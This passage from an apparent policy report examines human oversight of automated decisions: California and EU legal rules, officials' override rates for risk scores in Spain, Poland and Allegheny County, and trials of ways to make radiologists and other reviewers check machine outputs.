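The California law at issue in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician or other licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that person must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues involved. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quoted this provision, section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, in its ruling. Clarkson Law Firm also relies on a separate state regulation that requires a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims. Neither rule specifies how long a review must take. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine how a review lasting only seconds could comply.

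Drozd also concluded that federal law on employee benefits, which overrides many state laws, did not displace the California rule, because the rule regulates insurance. He reasoned in part that insurers will probably pay more claims if licensed professionals have to review them. He supported this with the patients' allegation that PxDx let Cigna deny claims it used to pay. But Cigna had paid at least some of those claims without any review, so the allegation is weak evidence about the effect of professional review.

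California has since made the duty more specific. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. A licensed professional has to make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses for these reviews, so an insurer would gain little from arguing that a matching list is not an algorithm. The Cigna plaintiffs rely on the older rule because their denials came before 2025.

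Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and "remain aware" of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. Knowing about this bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Wrong suggestions misled even the physicians who had taken a course in AI.

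Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a system like Lavender even in Europe.

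European data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the scope of that limit in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a woman's likelihood of repaying a loan, and a lender then refused her application. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the limit by having one firm score people and another act on the scores.

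This test depends on how much the score determines the outcome, so agreement rates, which researchers have also measured in public agencies, are more relevant than review times. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. But a high agreement rate has the weakness described earlier, because a flawless reviewer would also agree with an accurate system nearly always. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and no minimum time a person would have to spend on a case for the decision to count as theirs.

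None of these rules sets a minimum review time. The section of California's code that requires a professional to decide sets maximum times, such as five business days for many requests made before treatment. Article 14 comes closest to specifying an amount of checking. For most uses of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, it requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't set a time for either check.

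A legal minimum review time would be difficult to set, since a radiologist may need only seconds for a clear mammogram, while a disputed insurance claim may involve years of records. Reviewers could also meet the minimum by leaving a file open while they did something else. For a law like Senate Bill 1120, which lists what the reviewer has to consider, an inspector could instead check whether the doctor opened the patient's history before signing. Software can log that as easily as time, although opening a file doesn't prove that the doctor read it.

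## How often officials depart from risk scores in public services

Public agencies often store both a computer's risk score and the official's final decision, so researchers can count how often the two differ across thousands of ordinary cases. Two figures appear often in debates about human oversight. Spanish police officers accepted about 95% of computer ratings of domestic-violence risk, and Polish job-centre clerks accepted just over 99% of computer profiles of unemployed people. In all the systems below, the official saw a score for the case at hand and did not work through a ranked list.

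### What an override rate of 3% can show

Suppose a score is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, and officials change 30 of the results, or 3%. The share of wrong results then falls from 10% to 7% at best, if every change corrects a mistake, or rises to 13% at worst, if every change introduces one. The next table repeats the calculation for scores of different accuracy, assuming that each result is either right or wrong and that officials always change 3%.

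| Scores that are wrong | Final results wrong, at best | Final results wrong, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 3% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 7% | 13% |
| 25% | 22% | 28% |

A 3% override rate doesn't show whether officials rely too much on risk scores unless the true error rate is known. If only 1% of scores are wrong, officials who change 3% must have changed some correct ones, so they trust the scores too little. If 3% are wrong, they could have corrected every error and changed nothing else. If 25% are wrong, they left most of the errors in place. The override rate shows only that officials corrected at most 3% of scores.

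When a score is a forecast, even its true error rate may not show how often officials should depart from it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that predictions of human behaviour involve uncertainty that neither people nor machines can remove. A radiologist can in principle find a missed tumour in the image, but on the day a woman reports her husband, a police officer may have no evidence that he will attack her again despite his low score. If 10% of scores were wrong and all the errors were of this kind, an ideal official would change none of them.

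### Domestic-violence risk in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer more violence. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the Interior Ministry introduced it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the aggressor and the woman's circumstances. A fixed formula then combines the answers, giving more weight to those most closely linked to repeat violence in past cases.

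Until recently, the result was one of five levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". Each level brings its own protection. A woman at the low level gets occasional phone calls from the police, while one at the extreme level gets a permanent guard.

According to the system's own monograph, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the software ends each assessment by summarising the answers and prompting the officer to confirm whether they agree with the risk level. An officer who disagrees can choose another level and give reasons. The monograph puts agreement at about 95%, citing a 2014 work by Zurita.

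Many later reports repeat the 95% figure, but they are not independent sources for it. Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), an outside audit, takes it from the same work by Zurita. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study.

The 95% figure is also out of date, because it doesn't describe officers' responses to either of two later versions of the system. By late 2016, officers were using a new questionnaire with 39 risk indicators. In January 2025, the Interior Ministry's order *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced another protocol. The official statistics for May 2026, *Datos estadísticos* (2026), list only four levels, with "low" now at the bottom.

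Sources disagree about the other 5%. A summary of the Eticas audit, archived by the AI Incident Database, describes all of these cases as increases in the risk level. A news report in the same database adds that officers may only raise the level. The monograph mentions no such limit, and officers have lowered a level at least once.

del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the formula rated a woman's risk as low and the officers recorded it as "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. In September 2020, Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the deficient protection she had received. If the 5% included reductions like this one, officers raised the level in fewer than 5% of cases. The case also shows that an override isn't necessarily a sign of careful review, since these officers rejected the computer's result without looking for more evidence.

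The audit summary also reports that officers raise the level less often when they feel overworked. This would fit the idea that people accept a score more readily when rushed, but feeling overworked is not a measure of review time, and the 95% figure comes with no record of how long officers spent on each case. The protocol in the monograph sets deadlines for reassessment, such as 72 hours for an extreme risk and 30 days for a medium one, but these don't limit how long each assessment takes.

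An agreement rate can also hide an officer's influence, because the same officer answers the questions that produce the score. An officer who fears for a woman's safety could answer "yes" when unsure whether the man is jealous, then accept the higher risk level that results. The system would record agreement, although the officer's judgement had determined the level. An officer who wanted a lower level could answer "no".

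It is also hard to find out how often the formula is wrong. The monograph acknowledges that a higher rating triggers protection meant to prevent the predicted violence. If no attack follows, the rating may have been too high or the protection may have worked. An attack on a woman with a low rating is clearer evidence of a mistake, but researchers would still need to know whether the officer had information that could have revealed the mistake.

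### Prisoners in Catalonia

Catalonia's prisons use a system called RisCanvi, built from records of past releases, to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, justice professionals make the final decision and can disagree with the algorithm, but their evaluation seems to match its result in the great majority of cases. Eticas similarly describes staff as seeming to accept the result by default. Neither description is precise enough to serve as an override rate.

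An early trial of the system gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect from professionals who judge independently. Eticas reports that the Catalan authorities tested it for 16 months on 675 prisoners, with a comparison group of 225. The authorities said predictions were 67% reliable when professionals used only their own clinical criteria and 75% reliable when they also had the algorithm's support.

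Suppose these figures are the shares of correct yes-or-no predictions, and that the algorithm alone would also have been right 75% of the time. Unaided professionals would then have to disagree with it in at least 8% of cases, because their accuracy can differ only if their predictions do. If professionals who see the score agree with it more than 92% of the time, it has probably changed some of their judgements. That wouldn't necessarily be over-reliance, since following the more accurate predictor would have made them right more often.

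The tool and human experts may be closer in accuracy than the trial suggests. ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile of a computer scientist who has studied the tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If so, officials who always deferred to it would lose little accuracy on average, but they would give up the chance to catch its mistakes using their own evidence.

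A known weakness of the algorithm could help researchers test whether professionals check its results against other evidence. Euronews (2024) describes an audit by Dribia, a Spanish firm that had access to justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020. Dribia found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality, but the algorithm failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. If professionals were checking, they should have raised the risk level for these prisoners more often than for others with similar scores.

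An agreement rate also leaves out people whose score is missing or too old to use. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports on 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents, including self-harm, between 2017 and 2022. At the time of the incident, 5,785 of them (79%) had no valid RisCanvi assessment, either because staff had never done one or because it had passed its six-month limit. Reviewing existing scores more carefully could not have helped with these cases.

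*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. Its evidence comes from laws, technical assessments and institutional documents. High agreement between officials and risk scores is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it.

### Unemployed people in Poland

Poland introduced its profiling tool in 2014. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that job-centre staff interviewed every unemployed person with the help of a computer, which scored the answers and assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

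Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which reported the government's plan to scrap the system, describes some people as ending up in a group that officials had judged not worth the investment.

Clerks could refuse the computer's result, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch. Most often, this was because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

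The stated reasons suggest that automation bias was at most part of the explanation. A clerk may accept a profile without believing it in order to avoid blame, like the radiologists who felt legally compelled to follow up marks they doubted. More time would not remove the clerk's fear of blame. HIIG notes that the rules also made it difficult to move a person to another category, and AlgorithmWatch reports that the labour ministry wanted more standardised decisions.

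The clerks were short of time, but AlgorithmWatch gives no review times with the override figure, so researchers can't compare clerks who had more time with clerks who had less to see whether haste causes over-reliance. The low override rate shows that clerks corrected at most about 1% of profiles.

It is harder to establish how many profiles needed correcting, because the tool estimated a person's "employment potential", which no later event measures directly. Someone in the third profile who stayed unemployed might have had poor prospects from the start, or might have found work with the help that the profile ruled out. Some mistakes may also have come from the rules themselves. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies that arose as officials turned the law into an algorithm. A clerk who checked only whether the answers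 were accurate would not have noticed such mistakes.

Unemployed people could also influence the result, and according to HIIG, they tried to manipulate the system in various ways. A clerk who accepted a profile based on tactical answers may have relied too much on the applicant rather than on the computer.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence because researchers could later identify which scores were wrong. In August 2016, the county began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a machine-learned score from 1 to 20 for each call. The score reflected how likely a child was to be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Workers used the score, the caller's account and county records to decide which calls to investigate. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the system flagged the call as a "mandatory"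 investigation, although workers could still decline with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the system had been feeding the model some wrong values, including zeros where there should have been data. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They analysed 11,802 calls, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

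| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score above the flag threshold, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score above the flag threshold, after the tool | 71% |
| Flag shown, whether or not correct | 66% |
| Flag shown by mistake | 57% |

Allegheny workers declined to investigate 34% of all flagged calls and 43% of those flagged by mistake, so they were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Their overall override rate was also far higher than the Polish clerks' rate. Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, so a formal barrier alone doesn't explain why the Polish rate was so low.

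The two rates measure slightly different things. Polish clerks had to accept or refuse the profile itself, while Allegheny workers had to decide whether to investigate, and the risk score was only one consideration. An Allegheny worker could believe a high score and still decline to investigate because the county had recently investigated the family.

Workers also departed from scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been sound, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others. In the breast-screening experiment described earlier, by contrast, readers handled false flags better than cancers the software had missed.

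A hotline worker could find the missing information in the county's records, unlike a reader searching a mammogram for an unmarked cancer. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to these records was a key reason for the resistance. The workers had also learned to make decisions before the tool existed, so new recruits might rely on it more. The researchers mention time to inspect the records as another factor, but they report no review times, so their study can't show whether workers who took longer caught more of the wrong scores.

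Workers only partly resisted the mistaken scores. They still investigated 57% of the calls flagged by mistake, and outside the highest scores they responded less clearly to scores that were too high. A family whose correct score fell just below the threshold might still have needed a visit, so the 57% isn't a rate of commission errors. To measure that rate, researchers would need decisions made on the same calls without the scores, and a way to judge which decisions were right.

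Calls that deserved a flag led to investigations at about the same rate whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The rate for all such calls had risen from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. These results are difficult to reconcile because a falsely low score is unlikely to have prompted a worker to investigate. The tool may have led workers to pay more attention to the records behind the scores, or the calls with falsely low scores may have been more serious in other ways.

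### Judges and pretrial scores

In parts of the United States, judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Supporters expected these scores to reduce jailing sharply, but the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found either a smaller reduction or no effect. Researchers largely agree that a major reason was the wide variation in how far judges followed the recommendations.

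Officials who depart from a risk score aren't necessarily correcting its mistakes. Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that the gap in jailing between Black and white defendants widened after judges began using scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores' recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black, so Black defendants were more likely to lose the benefit of a favourable score.

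De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had made errors in calculating the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too short but discounted those that were mistakenly too long. These errors did not involve a computer score, but the result suggests that reviewers may resist mistakes in one direction much more than in the other. A single override rate would conceal this difference.

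### Advice that matches existing beliefs

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than they follow a human expert. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias.

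The experiment is evidence against special deference to computers, but it can't rule out too much deference to advice in general, because people could give too much weight to an algorithm and just as much to a human expert. The physicians mentioned earlier may have done this, since they did about equally badly with wrong advice from either source.

A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. The civil servants again showed no special deference to the algorithm, and they showed no selective adherence. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination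 in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert to bias.

Professional beliefs can have a similar effect to stereotypes. In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not increase the officers' trust in them. Such officers can correct a faulty score when their intuition is sound, but they may also reject a correct score that conflicts with a prejudice. If a score reflects an officer's own prejudice, the officer will agree with it, and the agency's records will show no override.

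## Trials of ways to make reviewers check

Hospitals and agencies can try to reduce over-reliance by changing when reviewers see the machine's output or which cases reach them. Researchers have tested some of these changes on working radiologists and other doctors, and others only in simulation. The trials with people used single suggestions or fixed-rule alerts, so their results may not hold for a ranked worklist.

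### Showing the advice before or after a first decision

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Reviewers who have to record an answer before seeing the machine's can't anchor on the machine's answer, though they may anchor on their own.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a trial with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence percentage for every finding and added a red flag to those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the image, and the other eight had to give a provisional answer first.

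| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Findings reported, AI confidence 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| Findings reported, AI confidence 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

(The accuracy figures cover only the findings on which experts usually agree.)

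The two middle rows are the best evidence of anchoring. A finding at 61% confidence is only slightly more likely to be real than one at 58%, but only the first gets a flag. Across the flagging threshold, the share of findings reported rose by 28 points among radiologists who saw the flags immediately and by 15 points among those who answered before seeing them. The flag can explain little of the 15 points, because the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output.

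Answering first made radiologists 4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong, though that difference could be due to chance, and 2 points less accurate when it was right. Taken at face value, these figures mean answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, and the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%. The benefit of answering first would be larger where following a wrong flag does much more harm than ignoring a correct one.

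Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow people down, but the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. This is weak evidence that the step takes no extra time. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six, so with 19 people, a true difference of a minute could have gone unnoticed. Everyone also had to work through the same list of 33 findings, so the AI could save little time in either group.

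An ultrasound experiment suggests that reviewers can benefit less from good advice when they answer before seeing it. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) had three radiologists rate 500 breast lesions unaided and then again after seeing a machine-learning risk score. At least four weeks later, the radiologists rated 450 of the same lesions with the score beside the images from the start. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a radiologist would rate a random cancer as more suspicious than a random harmless lesion. Average accuracy was 0.75 unaided, 0.78 when the radiologists saw the score after their first rating, and 0.82 when they saw it with the images. The software alone reached 0.86.

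The radiologists therefore got about half as much benefit from the score when they had already committed to an assessment. But all three used the simultaneous display last, so practice may have contributed to the difference. The lead author worked for Koios Medical, the software's vendor. The experiment did not separate lesions that the software scored wrongly from the rest, so it can't show whether the simultaneous display also led to more commission errors. It did not report reading times either.

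*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured review time. Eight radiologists looked for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first round, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In the second round, at least 30 days later, they read a report on how accurate they and the AI had been, then reviewed scans with the AI's suggestion shown from the start. The table covers the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds.

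| | Accuracy | Share of cancers detected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% | 81.2% | 123 s |
| Own diagnosis first, then AI | 65.7% | 85.9% | 145 s |
| AI shown immediately, after feedback | 64.7% | 87.5% | 116 s |
| AI alone | 70.0% | 93.8% | |

The 145 seconds include the 123 that radiologists spent on their own diagnosis. Reviewers who read the case in full and then consult the AI take slightly longer than they would without it. The total can fall below the unaided time only if they rush the first reading because they know they will see the AI's result, which defeats the purpose of reading first. A compulsory unaided reading would also remove the small saving on clear images in the Korean chest X-ray study, which came from knowing the AI's result in advance.

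A hospital can limit the downside by holding back only some of the output, as the German screening software did with its warning about the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. This doesn't prevent omission errors, which occur in the low-scored cases. In a ranked worklist, a case's position also reveals its score before anyone opens it. For the first reading to be unaided, the software would have to hide the ranking, at least within broad bands of urgency.

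### Making reviewers decide, wait or give a reason

An unaided first decision is a cognitive forcing function, a step meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

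Experiments with laypeople have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to give their own answer before seeing it. In another, by Green and Chen, answering first made predictions only marginally more accurate. Fogliato found no difference in an earlier experiment.

Other designs show the AI's advice only on request, or make people wait for it with a "slow algorithm". Both reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but decisions took longer. Of the designs in these experiments, the slow algorithm comes closest to a minimum review time, though people didn't have to spend the wait examining the case. None of the trials with radiologists, doctors or officials made reviewers spend a set time on a case before deciding.

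*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The steps worked especially badly for participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking. Such people can presumably enter a quick first answer without looking closely at the evidence.

Reviewers may also resent the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* reports that people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists who answered first called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Introducing such a step may lead staff to ignore the AI when it is right.

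Fogliato and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, in which radiologists write down a reason, or ask a colleague, only when they disagree with the AI about a critical finding. This would take little time overall, but it makes disagreeing slower than agreeing, which gives hurried reviewers a reason to accept the AI's answer. Spanish police officers face a similar incentive because they have to justify changing a risk level but not accepting it. Asking for supporting evidence in both cases would remove this incentive. However, a longer form doesn't guarantee that reviewers will think about the case. Alerts at Duke that needed a typed or menu response stayed open longer, but nobody showed that the decisions were better.

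### Telling reviewers how often the machine is wrong

In the earlier model of checking, a reviewer who underestimates the machine's error rate stops checking too soon, so telling them the true rate should make them check for longer.

The feedback that Chen and colleagues gave their radiologists is a partial test of one way to make reviewers check. Before the second round, each radiologist saw their own accuracy without the AI, the AI's accuracy, and how often changing their mind had helped or hurt. They had to answer a question about these figures before continuing.

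These radiologists had been trusting the AI too little. In the first round, they disagreed with it on about 30% of scans and deferred to it in only a fifth of those cases. When they kept their own answer, they were right 44% of the time. In the second round, they went along with the AI slightly more often (78.4% of cases, up from 75.5%) but were no more accurate on the scans that appeared in both rounds.

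Because the feedback arrived together with the new order of display, the experiment can't separate their effects. It also shows little about reviewers who trust a machine too much, since they would need unfavorable feedback about it rather than favorable. A more basic limitation is that reviewers can't tell from an average error rate which cases are wrong. Explanations of individual results might help them identify those cases, but *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

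Chen and colleagues got a better result by taking a majority vote of the eight AI-assisted radiologists, which was right on 73.3% of scans in the first round, compared with 69.3% for the AI alone. But eight readings of 145 seconds each take more than 19 minutes in total per scan, and in the second round the vote was no more accurate than the AI.

### Switching off the less serious alerts

One proposed remedy for alert fatigue is to remove the least useful alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tried this. In January 2014, the hospital stopped showing fixed-rule warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity but kept those about severe ones. The researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

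| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug orders that set off any alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Alerts accepted, all types | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Interaction alerts shown alone | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Of these, accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Allergy alerts shown alone, accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Duplicate-drug alerts shown alone, accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Accepting an alert meant cancelling the order. The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled after intermediate warnings were removed, but doctors may not have changed their behaviour. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the combined rate before the change would have been 2.1%, and removing the intermediate warnings would by itself have raised it to 3.9%. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, since their records from before the change did not distinguish the two levels.

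Allergy and duplicate-drug alerts are a better test, because the hospital didn't change the rules for them. If doctors had become less tired of alerts, they should have accepted more of these too, but acceptance of allergy alerts fell and acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same. This comparison is also imperfect, because many of these alerts appeared alongside an intermediate warning before the change, and the researchers could only interpret responses to alerts that appeared alone.

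The change did spare staff some interruptions. About 22,600 fewer orders set off an alert in the second period. If each alert took 8 seconds, the median for interaction alerts at the children's hospital described earlier, this would have saved about 50 hours in total, or roughly three minutes per person over five months for the more than 900 staff.

The number of accepted interaction alerts also fell, from 398 to 175. Some of the 223 lost alerts might have prevented harm. The study didn't measure prescribing errors or the time spent on each alert, and it could not show whether doctors who cancelled an order later placed it again. It shows that a hospital can remove many alerts with few resources, but not that doctors check the remaining ones more carefully.

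### Planting cases with known answers

An office can add cases with known answers to the queue and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and reveals that the threat was artificial after the screener has decided. This gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and gives managers a detection rate for each screener.

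For a ranked worklist, the most informative case to plant is a true positive that the AI scored low, because it tests for omission errors. Naturally occurring cases of this kind are too rare to measure how often a reader catches them. At the rate in the German study's control group, a clinic would need about 217,000 mammograms tagged "normal" to collect 50 detectable cancers. If it planted one known cancer in every 100 cases, it would have 50 after 5,000 cases. A reader who caught 40 of them would have a measured detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

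Planting also makes true cases less rare, which might counteract the low-prevalence effect. But one planted case in 100 may be too few, because people in Wolfe's experiment missed targets about twice as often when targets appeared one time in 100 as when they appeared one time in ten. Planting one case in ten would give reviewers about 11% more cases to read and might lead them to raise more false alarms.

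An airport's detection rate for artificial weapons doesn't show how many real ones get through, because nobody counts the weapons that screeners miss. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, for example from an odd file number, and pay attention only to those. In a hospital or benefits office, the software would have to withdraw each planted case before anyone stopped a payment or phoned a patient who didn't exist.

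### Auditing unflagged cases at random

In a random audit, reviewers examine a random sample of the cases that the machine would have let through. Unlike planted cases, these are real, so the audit can estimate how often the machine is wrong about the cases it lets through. Reviewers should not see the machine's score, because it could bias the estimate.

An audit itself finds few of the missed cases. In the earlier invented example, the 9,850 unflagged cases included 36 true ones. Auditing one in ten of the unflagged cases without error would take 985 reviews and find about four true ones. From those four, the office could conclude only that the unflagged cases probably included between 11 and 102 true ones.

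*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes how audits could determine which cases need human review. A learned model scores each payment for fraud. The software may approve payments below a certain score only if past audits show, with high confidence, that no more than 2% of them are fraudulent. Otherwise, an analyst has to review them all. On one day in the test, the software had results from 6,643 earlier audits, which had found 85 frauds (1.3%). Allowing for chance, the rate could have been as high as 1.9%, so the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts would have had to review the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved payments, a total of 798.

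More auditing therefore reduces workload by providing evidence that lets the software approve more payments, but also adds to it because each audit is itself a review. The next table gives Deng's totals for one dataset of online payments, with audit results arriving after three days. The two middle columns are calculated from the totals.

| Audit rate | Payments needing ordinary review | Audits | Total human review |
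|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Auditing 10% of approved payments gave analysts less work than auditing 5%, because the extra evidence removed more ordinary reviews than the audits added. Beyond 10%, few ordinary reviews were left to remove. On two other datasets, one of card payments and one of Bitcoin transactions, auditing 20% gave the least work when audit results arrived immediately.

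Old audits may also be misleading if fraud is changing. When Deng allowed for the fraud rate rising each day by 2.5% of the permitted limit, the share of online payments that the software could approve fell from 84% to 5%. Under a stricter limit, with no more than 0.1% of approved payments allowed to be fraudulent, the software could approve none. Small audits may therefore be inadequate in cancer screening and other fields where even rare misses matter.

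Deng simulated the audits using public datasets with known answers. No analysts took part, so the study doesn't show how accurately people would audit. Deng counted reviews rather than minutes, and an analyst who expects nearly every audited payment to be genuine may hurry through the audits.

### Removing low-scoring cases from human review

An organisation could also have its software remove low-scoring cases from the queue, so that reviewers have more time for the rest. It then has to choose the cutoff score.

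*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose it. The researchers used Mirai, an openly available machine-learning model, to score 114,229 mammograms from one American centre, of which 864 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. The radiologists' original decisions were on record, so the researchers could simulate what would have happened if the software had removed the low-scoring mammograms.

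To count missed cancers, they start with all the cancers among the removed mammograms and subtract those that radiologists had missed anyway. They then subtract any extra cancers that radiologists might find among the remaining mammograms, now that there are fewer to read and a larger share of them show cancer. Nobody knows how many that would be. The last column assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had originally missed in the remaining mammograms.

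| Highest score removed | Mammograms removed | Cancers removed | Of these, originally found by radiologists | Cancers originally missed among those kept | Net change in missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 129 | 9 fewer |
| 0.09 | 60,493 (53%) | 109 | 65 | 104 | 34 more |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 66 | 121 more |

A standard statistical rule that gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity would choose 0.20. That threshold removes three-quarters of the work, but even if radiologists then found all 66 cancers they had originally missed, the number of women with a missed cancer would rise by 75. Bernstein and colleagues also consider a threshold that causes no overall increase in missed cancers, about 0.05 under the 30% assumption.

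The safety of the lower threshold depends on that assumption. Radiologists would have to find at least 23% of the 129 cancers they had missed to make up for the 30 newly lost. Removing the low-scoring mammograms raises the share with cancer only from 0.76% to 1.1%. A tenfold increase only halved misses in Wolfe's experiment, so this much smaller one probably wouldn't be enough by itself. Reading fewer mammograms might help, as might knowing that the software had kept a case for review, but that knowledge could also lead radiologists to recall more healthy women.

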